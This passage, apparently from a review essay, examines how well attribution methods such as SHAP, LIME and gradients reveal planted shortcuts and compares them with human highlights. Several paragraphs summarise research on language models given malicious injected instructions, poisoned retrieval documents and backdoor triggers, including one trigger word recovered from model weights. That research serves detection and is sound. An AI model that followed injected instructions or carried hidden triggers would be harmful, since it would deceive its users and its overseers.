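The share should be close to 100%, because the rest of the image contained no information about the label. The best method was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other features. It put 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Random scores would put about 40% there, so SHAP did clearly better than chance, but almost a third of its attribution went to pixels that could not have helped the classifier.

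The results depended on the type of alteration, and methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type. This is a problem for overseers, who can already see large watermarks and need the method to find small ones.

One text experiment used beer reviews with randomly assigned labels. It changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%. One likely reason the share was so low is that an LSTM combines each word with its neighbours before the attention layer processes it, so the model can get information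 about an article from the word next to it.

In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were decoys unrelated to the label. One model put its attention only on the informative articles, but this pattern disappeared when Zhou and colleagues trained the same model ten more times. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every model was over 97% accurate. An attention map that looks right may therefore be due to chance in one training run.

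They also tested two systems in which a selector passes a few words to a predictor, including one from Lei and colleagues (2016). Without decoys, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly. With decoys, they still selected almost only articles, but some of these were decoys, especially in Lei and colleagues' system. An overseer would see correctly that articles matter but would wrongly conclude that those in both halves do.

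### Building the model as well as the data

High accuracy shows that a model uses the planted feature, but not that the model uses all of that feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while using only the objects near the edge. A benchmark that treated all the objects as ground truth would have penalised a method for correctly leaving out the central ones.

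The token-in-context shortcut has a similar gap. All the synthetic test texts contain the extra token, so a model that ignored it and always followed "#0" or "#1" would still score 100%. The decoys in the training data discourage this, and the size of BERT's gradients suggests that BERT uses both tokens. But the two accuracy checks don't rule it out, and a precision of 0.5 could in principle be correct for the LSTM.

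Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they know exactly what it uses. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. All pixels in those colours matter equally. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which makes it about the size of a small image classifier.

Integrated gradients failed the test when it started from a black image and passed when it started from the true background, a dark grey hard to tell apart from black. Occlusion was similarly sensitive. LIME first divides an image into segments, and whether it passed depended on the program that drew them. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often misjudged whether they counted for or against the answer. These failures concern settings an analyst has to guess when working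 with a real model, which agrees with what Bastings and colleagues found for integrated gradients on BERT.

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the ground truth, they could also evaluate deletion tests. They ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the ground truth, then correlated this ranking with the rankings from three tests that insert or remove pixels. They did this for the basic network and for a version that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

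| Test | Basic network | Network that responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N checks whether the total attribution of a group of pixels predicts the effect of removing them. All three tests became less reliable when the network received inputs unlike any it was built for, and insertion became useless. This directly supports the concern about out-of-distribution inputs, but only for a simple network that nobody would use in practice. Zhang and colleagues present their set-up as a way to catch bad methods, because a method that passes may still fail on trained models. They did not test text or transformers, which underlie BERT and current language models.

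Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, make a more modest claim about the ground truth. Their benchmark, BAM, is only partly synthetic because it uses trained networks and real objects pasted into photographs of scenes. Its 100,000 images combine ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. One classifier learns to name the object and another the scene. Without the objects, the object classifier's accuracy falls from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of chance, while the scene classifier's rises slightly. Yang and Kim claim only that a pasted dog matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, not that they know how much it matters to either. A good attribution method should therefore give the dog a higher score for the object classifier.

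Yang and Kim measured this difference and added two tests of whether methods highlight things that don't matter. In the first, a method should give a pasted object a lower score than the part of the scene the object covers, because the scene classifier does better without the object. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the last layers of an image network to produce a coarse map, made the fewest mistakes. In the second, they adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to an image left the classifier's output almost unchanged. Most methods still gave the dog much more attribution than the pixels it replaced, in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were again GradCAM and plain gradients. A person looking at the other maps would probably conclude that the model had used the dog.

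Yet plain gradients did poorly at showing the difference between the two classifiers, so even BAM doesn't produce a single ranking. Zhou and colleagues criticise another BAM experiment, in which a dog appears in only some types of scene. The scene classifier could then use the dog, the scene or both. Yang and Kim removed the dog to check whether the classifier used it, but accuracy might have dropped partly because the image had become unusual.

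### Choosing what to plant

The researcher's idea of a shortcut determines what the benchmark tests. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of particular tokens partly because attribution methods score tokens. A model might instead rely on how many words two sentences share, or on a grammatical pattern. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could work out even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. An attribution method can therefore do very well on their benchmark and still be of little use for finding such a shortcut.

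Most planted features are also easy to recognise once highlighted. Anyone who sees "#0" at the top of a ranking will know something is wrong, but a highlighted name or a slightly unusual article might not attract attention. The benchmark measures whether the method ranks the feature highly, not whether a person would notice it and understand what it means. Adebayo and colleagues later studied shortcuts that the person using the method didn't know about.

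Planting may also create an unusually strong dependence. An invented token that always reveals the label has no other meaning to the model, while a real rating appears alongside much other evidence. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* criticises earlier tests for covering only such extreme cases. Its experiments planted actors' names, usually in only 72 of 24,862 training reviews. The names influenced GPT-2's predictions without fully determining them. When an actor linked to negative reviews replaced the original actor in positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%.

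The paper then compared the scores that attribution methods gave to planted names and to random names in the same reviews. This test requires only that the planted name matter more than a random one, not that it matter most in the review. LIME and the paper's own method, which traces the output of influential attention components back to the input, both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The paper's method was also better at finding a rating that nobody had planted, "4/10". It gave "10" a higher score than "4", since the model can interpret the rating only after reading both numbers.

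Once the other features matter too, the correct attribution share is no longer obvious. Zhou and colleagues calculated what it should be under one common definition, the Shapley value, which SHAP tries to estimate. The planted feature's value is its average contribution to accuracy when added to nothing and when added to the original features. In a two-label task, a nearly perfect model should then give the planted feature a share of at least

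1.5 − *r*

If the labels are random (*r* = 0.5), the share is 1. If 80% of the original labels remain, any share from 0.7 upwards is acceptable. For watermarks, SHAP's scores fell as *r* rose, as they should, but for the other alterations even SHAP's did not. A planted feature is more realistic when the input also contains real evidence for the label, as with the rating in a film review, but the benchmark then has a range of acceptable answers instead of an exact one.

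### Newer language models

Gradients may not work as well on models that generate text as they did on BERT. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted misleading passages in long inputs to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, then tested whether attribution methods could find the passages that caused the model's wrong answers. In one set of tests, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents that averaged more than 10,000 words. In another, they added false texts to a collection from which the system retrieved 50 documents per question. The table gives the range of precision over three datasets for each set of tests.

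| Method | Malicious instructions | False documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Shapley values | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 |
| LIME | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Running the model on each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 |

Gradient size, the best method for BERT, was the worst here. On the malicious instructions, it did little better than picking passages at random. As with a rating repeated in a review's title, removing one passage at a time missed most of the copies. Running the model on each passage alone usually found them, but it would miss an answer that the model had pieced together from two passages.

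This is not a clean comparison between old and new models, because Wang and colleagues scored passages instead of tokens, used much longer texts and added the misleading material to the input instead of the training data. They also counted every planted passage as responsible, although the model may have used only some of the copies. Still, Bastings and colleagues had found that the best method for BERT was not the best for an LSTM, and gradients often scored close to chance in Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on newer open models. A team checking a current model would do better to repeat the planting procedure on a copy of it than to rely on the old ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a trial run before any real analysis.

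Recent work also applies attribution to features inside the model. Researchers often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution to such features on the smallest version of GPT-2, using pairs of sentences that differed only in an added or removed sentiment cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attribution scores separated relevant features from irrelevant ones with a result of 0.792 for added cues and 0.520 for removed ones. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same weakness with missing watermarks in a very different kind of network.

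*LLM Forensics (2026)* studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted trigger linked to French output. Some internal features in the late layers can receive high attribution because they help the model produce French, even though changing them does not control the planted behaviour. The paper therefore uses attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that remove or strengthen the features. An overseer who didn't know the trigger could easily mistake a feature involved in writing French for the cause of the switch to French. Knowing the trigger in advance makes it possible to notice this mistake.

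Input attribution can't find a planted feature that is missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models (2025)* gives the example of a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images. GradCAM could not reveal this from a misclassified image without the patch. Searching for the training images that had most influenced the prediction did reveal it, because those images showed sheep with the patch.

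An overseer looking for a language model's hidden trigger phrase may have no example of it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights (2026)* describes a search for the phrase in the model's weights. In one case, the search ranked all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and put "ledger", one of the four pieces of the real trigger, first. A search succeeded only if its top candidate was part of the trigger, and near-synonyms did not count. The researchers had also trained the model on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to normal behaviour, so a method could not succeed merely by detecting that some phrase had received special training.

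## Whether agreement with people tracks what the model uses

Planting a feature requires training a new copy of the model, while human highlights already exist for many datasets. If a method's highlights tended to be faithful when they agreed with people's, benchmark builders could use human highlights instead of planting features. Several studies have looked for this relationship, with conflicting results.

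### Correlations close to zero

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether highlights that match human ones are also more faithful, using e-SNLI and three models, GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B. For each sentence pair, they calculated how much a method's highlight overlapped with the human one (IOU) and how often it beat random tokens (ICE's win rate). They then correlated the two numbers across 351 to 493 pairs, separately for each model and for attention and gradients. All six correlations lay between −0.018 and 0.033, and none differed significantly from zero, so overlap with the human highlight did not help predict faithfulness.

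They call this strong evidence that faithfulness and plausibility are "orthogonal". The samples are large enough to rule out a strong relationship, since the margin of error with 400 pairs is only about 0.1 in either direction. But the result covers one dataset, whose annotation rules kept some relevant words out of the human highlights. In a separate test of three prompts, GPT-2 also classified only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, about what guessing among three labels would achieve, so there is little reason to expect it to use the words that people consider decisive.

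The highlights in this test were also not very faithful. With deletion, the average win rates of these three models on e-SNLI ranged from 29.5% to 71.1%, where 50% is chance. The correlation test did not include Llama 3.1, whose gradients reached 97.2%. If most highlights are close to random, there is little faithfulness for human agreement to track. The test should be repeated on the models and methods that did best.

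A different measure of faithfulness could also give a different correlation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that common measures, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, disagree, so choosing one "cannot be treated as a neutral measurement decision". ICE's win rates also depend on the operator, sometimes heavily.

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased news sentences, in which trained annotators had highlighted the biased words. They masked those words, restored the original activity of the 30 most influential attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and measured how much of the model's ability to detect bias came back. This recovery was not consistently related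 to how well the model's highlights matched the annotators'. The RoBERTa models had some of the best agreement but often recovered little, while several BERT models recovered more despite weaker agreement.

Eight models are too few to establish much, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also measure how concentrated the computation is, not whether a highlight is accurate. A model could rely on exactly the words that experts marked and still spread the computation over hundreds of heads.

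### Deleting what people marked

Researchers can also run deletion tests directly on the human highlights, without an attribution method. Carton, Rathore and Tan did this for six datasets, four of them from ERASER, in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020). When they removed the words that people had marked, the probability that RoBERTa gave to its original answer fell by 0.3 to 0.5 on average. People had therefore marked words that mattered to the model, though they had often missed others that also mattered.

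On five of the six datasets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are simpler and usually less accurate. Removing the marked words also hardly affected the simpler models, so their outputs may just not respond much to missing text. The difference in sufficiency therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the simpler models use evidence more as people do.

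Some of the individual cases show how differently a human rationale can fail. Carton and colleagues reverse the sufficiency scale, so that 1 is the best score and 0 the worst:

| Text | What happened | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an album's release year, with a source | The annotator left out the album's title, which the model needed | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| A comment with two personal attacks | The annotator marked one, and the other was enough for the model | 1.0 | 0.001 |
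| A man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying" on it | The model could not recognise a contradiction from these two words alone | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| A friendly comment | The annotator marked nothing, and the model's default answer was "no attack" | 0.971 | 0.0 |

The people were wrong in the album example, and the model was wrong in the couch example. The test gives an empty highlight a nearly perfect sufficiency score for the friendly comment. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the result for an empty text. They conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

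They also tested RoBERTa on only the text that people had marked. Its accuracy fell on e-SNLI but rose on MultiRC, the dataset of questions about passages. The unmarked sentences in those passages had apparently misled the model, so it must have been using text that people considered irrelevant.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared human rationales with highlights that four open language models produced for their own answers. They masked the highlighted tokens step by step and measured how quickly each model lost its preference for the correct answer. On film reviews and news articles about forced labour, the models' highlights were at least as faithful as the human ones, especially over the first 10% of tokens. Over those first tokens, both generally did better than two gradient-based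 attribution methods.

This conflicts with *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, which found attribution methods more faithful than prompting. The difference may come partly from the order in which Brandl and Eberle masked the tokens. The people and the models had marked which tokens mattered without ranking them, so the researchers searched for the order that weakened the model's preference fastest. For the attribution methods, they used the rankings the methods produced. When they masked the models' highlights in random order, the effect was smaller.

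Brandl and Eberle also used only texts the model had classified correctly. This probably makes human rationales look more faithful, because a model that gives the wrong answer is more likely to have used something people would not mark.

### A good score without access to the model

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, conclude that an explanation can be both faithful to the model and plausible to people. They asked GPT-4, standing in for a human expert, to rank the words in a text by their influence on the label. On samples of 74 to 86 texts, its rankings correlated with an NLP researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86. GPT-4 saw the text and the label but had no access to the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers whose decisions it was supposed to explain.

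Lu and Ma then ran the same deletion tests on its rankings and on those of six attribution methods. The table shows comprehensiveness on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic.

| Source of the ranking | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Attention | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.27 | 0.23 |
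| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.13 | 0.12 |

GPT-4 beat every gradient and attention method, and tied with LIME on RoBERTa. It did this by choosing words that fit the topic, which the classifiers evidently also used.

Their other evidence is weaker. For short film reviews and voice commands, they report that the top four words chosen by Shapley values or LIME overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60%. But these texts average only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by about half. They also found that GPT-4's full rankings correlated only weakly with those of the attribution methods. For highlights that link phrases in different parts of the input, Sun reports a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement.

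The studies conflict partly because they compare different things. Basu and Chakraborty compare the faithfulness of a method's individual highlights, while Lu and Ma compare averages over whole datasets. A model that does its task well will often use the same evidence as people, so a human-like ranking can score well on average. An overseer cannot tell from that average which highlights are wrong.

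### Keeping human judgement out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that researchers state whether they are testing faithfulness or plausibility, and keep human judgement of explanations out of any test of faithfulness. People can't see what the model did, so their judgement measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human-provided gold labels in these tests, because an attribution method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and gold labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do.

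They extend the warning to studies in which people work with a model and its explanations. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights contain no information about which words the model used.

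These guidelines still allow people to design the test, for example by choosing which feature to plant, because this does not require them to judge whether a highlight looks reasonable.

### Ninety ordinary cases and ten unexpected ones

A benchmark that rewards agreement with people can give a higher score to a method that is less accurate about the model. Suppose the benchmark contains 100 film reviews. In 90 of them, the model uses the word that a person would mark, such as "dull". In the other 10, it uses a rating that nobody would mark. Method A always highlights what the model used, so it agrees with people on 90 reviews. Method B always highlights what a person would mark, so it agrees with people on all 100 but is wrong about what the model used in 10.

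| Method | Agrees with people | Shows what the model used | Ratings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0 of 10 |

A benchmark based on human highlights ranks B first, by 100 to 90, although B misses every case in which the model did something unexpected. B doesn't need access to the model. GPT-4 was in a similar position when it ranked words for Lu and Ma.

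More generally, if the model uses something unexpected in a share *q* of cases, a perfectly faithful method agrees with people in a share of

1 − *q*

A method that scores higher than this must be wrong about the model in some cases. Benchmark builders don't know *q*, so they can't tell when a higher score stops being an improvement. If the model relied on a rating in only one review out of 100, A would score 99 and B would score 100, a difference that would be easy to dismiss even though B would miss the rating.

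If we replaced agreement with a perfect measure of faithfulness, A would rank first, but averaging over all 100 reviews could still hide the problem. Suppose method C is right about 81 of the 90 ordinary reviews and 9 of the 10 unexpected ones, and highlights irrelevant words in the rest. C is then right 90 times, as often as B, so the two have the same average, even though an overseer looking for unexpected behaviour should prefer C.

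Reporting the 10 reviews separately removes the problem. A finds all 10 ratings, C finds 9 and B finds none. The benchmark has to score these reviews against what the model used, because scoring them against human highlights would give B full marks and A zero.

To separate agreement with people from accuracy about the model, the benchmark builder has to know both what people would mark in each review and what the model used. People can supply their marks, but for most texts nobody knows what the model used.

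A builder can find this out for some texts by planting a feature in a copy of the model, or by changing the ratings in real reviews and keeping the reviews whose label flips. Both methods test only features the builder thought of, such as ratings, so the separate score misses other kinds of surprise. Ten cases are also too few for a reliable result, because a method that finds 9 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. The builder should therefore collect many more such cases than would turn up by chance.

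### Where agreement is still useful

Overseers have to understand a highlight before they can act on it. In Brandl and Eberle's experiments, the attribution methods often gave their top scores to a marker at the start of the text, or to names of news agencies, dates and pieces of web addresses. The models need the opening marker for their internal processing, so its high score may be accurate, but an overseer can't do much with it.

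However, people can understand a highlight that they would never have made. Anyone can see what "3/10" means, even though the person in the example marked "dull". A developer who filtered out everything that people would not mark would lose the rating and the names of news agencies, which the model might use as a shortcut if one agency's articles were mostly about forced labour. Filtering out only tokens without content, such as the opening marker, is safer.

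Agreement with people might also help an overseer choose between two equally faithful methods. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, quote an earlier paper's view that a "higher-alignment explainer may be preferable" when two explainers are equally correct. This makes sense when several highlights are equally accurate, as with the "great, superb and beautiful" film, where a method may as well show the adjective that readers find clearest.

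It is hard to establish that two methods are equally faithful. B and C are each right in 90 of the 100 reviews, so their average faithfulness is the same. Using human agreement to break the tie would favour B, by 100 to 81, because B's mistakes all match what people expect. This tie-break is safe only if the methods are also equally faithful when the model does something unexpected.

Human highlights are more useful for checking the model than for checking the method. If an overseer already knows that a method is faithful, a disagreement with people suggests that the model may be using something it shouldn't. Method A disagrees with people in exactly the 10 reviews where the model used a rating, so she can find every case by reading only those 10. With C, she has to read 19 reviews, and the highlight shows the rating in 9 of them. B never disagrees with people, so it gives her no reviews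 to check.

Real annotators also miss evidence and disagree with each other, which adds false alarms. Still, checking 19 reviews is much less work than checking 100. Human highlights can be used this way only if the attribution method has already been tested by other means, because a disagreement with the highlights could come from an error in the method or a fault in the model.

### Training the model on human rationales

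If the model relied on the evidence that people mark, highlights could be both faithful and plausible. Several groups have tried to train models to do this. Resck and colleagues train text classifiers on full texts and on the marked words alone. They reward the classifier for scoring the correct label higher on the marked words than on random words from the same text.

In the main experiment, on hate speech, a small relative of BERT agreed with people slightly more after this training (AUPRC rose by 1.1 points), and its accuracy fell slightly (by 0.8 points). For a simpler model based on word frequencies, agreement rose by 7.0 points but accuracy fell by 9.4. Agreement rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by less than 3 points in eight of them.

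Jacovi and Goldberg have objected elsewhere that pursuing plausibility risks producing explanations that persuade users without being true. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the model's decisions and never train the attribution method. The distinction is fair, but their deletion tests don't show how much the decisions changed. Sufficiency improved by 0.25 on hate speech, perhaps only because the model had been trained on inputs containing just the marked words. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.03, so there is no sign that the model relied more on the marked words when it had the whole text.

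Chen and colleagues directly trained their models to put more attention weight on the words that experts had marked. On new sentences, this moved attention closer to the experts' marks in both RoBERTa models but further away in both BERT models. The training had mixed effects on how much of the models' ability to detect bias could be recovered from a few attention heads.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used planted shortcuts to test whether such training changes what a model relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. Each of three versions of the data had a different shortcut that also predicted the answer: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The outline of the clothing served as the human rationale. After training, they measured accuracy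 on images where the shortcut was random and so no longer helped.

Dembinsky and colleagues compared several ways of using the rationale. Some penalised the network for attribution outside the clothing or rewarded it for attribution that matched the outline. These increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on additional images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it improved the attribution maps less. They chose the strength of each kind of training by its accuracy on the same test, so all the accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated.

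The extra images worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, as with the coloured square. The gains were smaller and less consistent for a tint covering the whole image, which cutting out the clothing doesn't remove. Like the more successful approach of adding images, Resck and colleagues' method changes what the model reads during training. But they did not test it on planted shortcuts, and in most of their experiments they adjusted only the final layer of their language models.

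Dembinsky and colleagues explain the weaker results with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They had used plain gradients during training, and the maps from gradient methods improved most. The maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the input, moved less consistently towards the clothing.

One network that Dembinsky and colleagues retrained shows the danger for an overseer. It had relied heavily on the coloured square. After retraining with all their techniques combined, it was more accurate without the shortcut, relied less on the square, and produced maps that focused much more on the clothing. However, the maps were less faithful in a deletion test. The researchers suggest that the training had shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour.

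The same could happen with film reviews. A developer might train a classifier with a penalty for attribution on ratings until its gradient map highlights "dull", even though the classifier still partly relies on "3/10". An overseer who checks it with the same kind of map would conclude the training had worked. She should change the rating and see whether the label changes, or use an attribution method that played no part in the training.

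## Whether overseers find features they did not expect

An overseer who suspects that a film-review classifier relies on ratings can change a rating and see whether the label changes. If she hasn't thought of ratings, she has to notice them in the highlights, and this can fail in three ways. The attribution method may miss "3/10" and highlight "dull" instead. The reviews she inspects may contain no ratings, so even a perfect method could not highlight one. Or the method may highlight "3/10", but she may dismiss it as noise or because she thinks of an innocent explanation.

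Benchmarks with planted features, such as those of Bastings and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, mainly test whether an attribution method misses the planted feature, because the researchers choose inputs that can reveal it.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies people who don't know what shortcut a model is using. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images.

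They trained image classifiers on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying a dog's breed from a photograph. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class only. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children in the pre-puberty stage.

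They then checked whether each model relied on the feature. They took images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to some other class, added the feature, and ran the model again:

spurious score = share of these images that switch to the class linked with the feature

If a model assigns 100 untagged hands to stages other than pre-puberty, and 90 of them switch to pre-puberty when the tag is added, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as dependent on the feature if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The experiment therefore doesn't cover models that rely on a shortcut only part of the time.

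They tested four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and keeps only positive signals. They compared the resulting maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

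Each of their three measures applies this index to a different pair of maps:

- Known-signal detection takes an image with the feature and compares the dependent model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern takes an image without the feature and compares the dependent model's map with a normal model's. A high score is bad, because an overseer who has no example of the shortcut would see nothing unusual.
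- False alarm takes an image with the feature and compares the same two models. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model appears to rely on the feature as well.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the feature. The table gives the results for the tag in the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Better if | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
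|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | High | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Low | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation has the best score in the top row but the worst in every other row. It probably does badly in those rows because its maps depend too little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type produce much the same map whatever the weights in the network's upper layers are.

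### Do the scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods fail to reveal the tag or the stripe when the overseer doesn't know the shortcut. For the tag, guided backpropagation's scores fit this conclusion, but the other three methods have cause-for-concern scores of only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity or just above it on the researchers' scale. The dependent and normal models' maps looked quite different even on images without the tag, which should count in the methods' favour by the measure's definition.

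A similarity of 0.35 doesn't show whether the maps would alert anyone, because two normal models that started training from different random numbers might also produce maps that similar. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, so they could have measured this, but they don't report it. Even if they did, an engineer with a single finished model would have no normal model to compare it with.

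The evidence for false alarms is stronger. On the dog photographs, integrated gradients matched the ideal map of the tag almost as closely when the model ignored the tag (0.77) as when it relied on it (0.79). Plain gradients matched slightly better when the model ignored the tag (0.76 against 0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the model used it. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays (0.46 against 0.67 for integrated gradients), so the map was some help there.

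Tong and Kagal (2020) had already reported this problem in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*. Explanations of their biased models tended to suggest bias, but so did explanations of relatively unbiased models.

The methods missed the blur altogether. Even with the blur in the image, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. These scores may be low partly because the ideal map highlights all of the blur, while a model might use only a small patch of it.

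Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods other than attribution. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them specifically. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the results for the dependent and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. The second method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. More tagged images appeared among the top results if the model relied on the tag, but the user had to start from a tagged image and notice what the results had in common.

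### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might use shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image), TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

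| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: dependent model | Told: normal model | Told: dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned about the shortcut never conclusively rejected a model that depended on it. Among participants who had been warned, only the TCAV group did, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know about the shortcut.

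The explanations did have some effect on unwarned participants, who gave the dependent model a 3 with any explanation and a 4 without one. The differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated the normal model higher than the dependent one. The explanations apparently made people less sure of a bad model, which could be useful if it led them to investigate further. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general.

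Warning participants about possible shortcuts didn't help when they saw only predictions. They rated the dependent model 4 and the normal one 3. We can't tell from the ratings why participants failed to reject the dependent models. The maps may not have shown the shortcut clearly, or participants may have seen it and considered it unimportant.

### Training a program to read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the way Adebayo and colleagues measured success, and replace the human reader with a program. For each shortcut, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a second classifier, on explanations from 70 models of each kind, to tell from an explanation whether a model relied on the shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is this second classifier's accuracy on the remaining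 60 models. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a higher score means that the explanations contain more information about the shortcut.

Their models classified simple shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients, the scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. The program did well even on images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to classes unrelated to it. On the second dataset, it was right at least 98% of the time on such images, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that would help a person.

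They also compared the two measures on artificial maps. One set highlighted exactly what it should, and another was pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure gave 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, while EDS gave 0.82 and 0.51. This supports the objection that the older scores mean little without a baseline. However, Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images have a similarity close to 0, so the two groups probably scaled their maps differently, and the near-identical scores may not apply to the original results.

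The findings don't conflict, because Cardozo and colleagues ask whether the maps contain information about the shortcut, while Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a person would act on it. Both can be right if the maps contain the information but people can't see it. Cardozo and colleagues did not test human readers.

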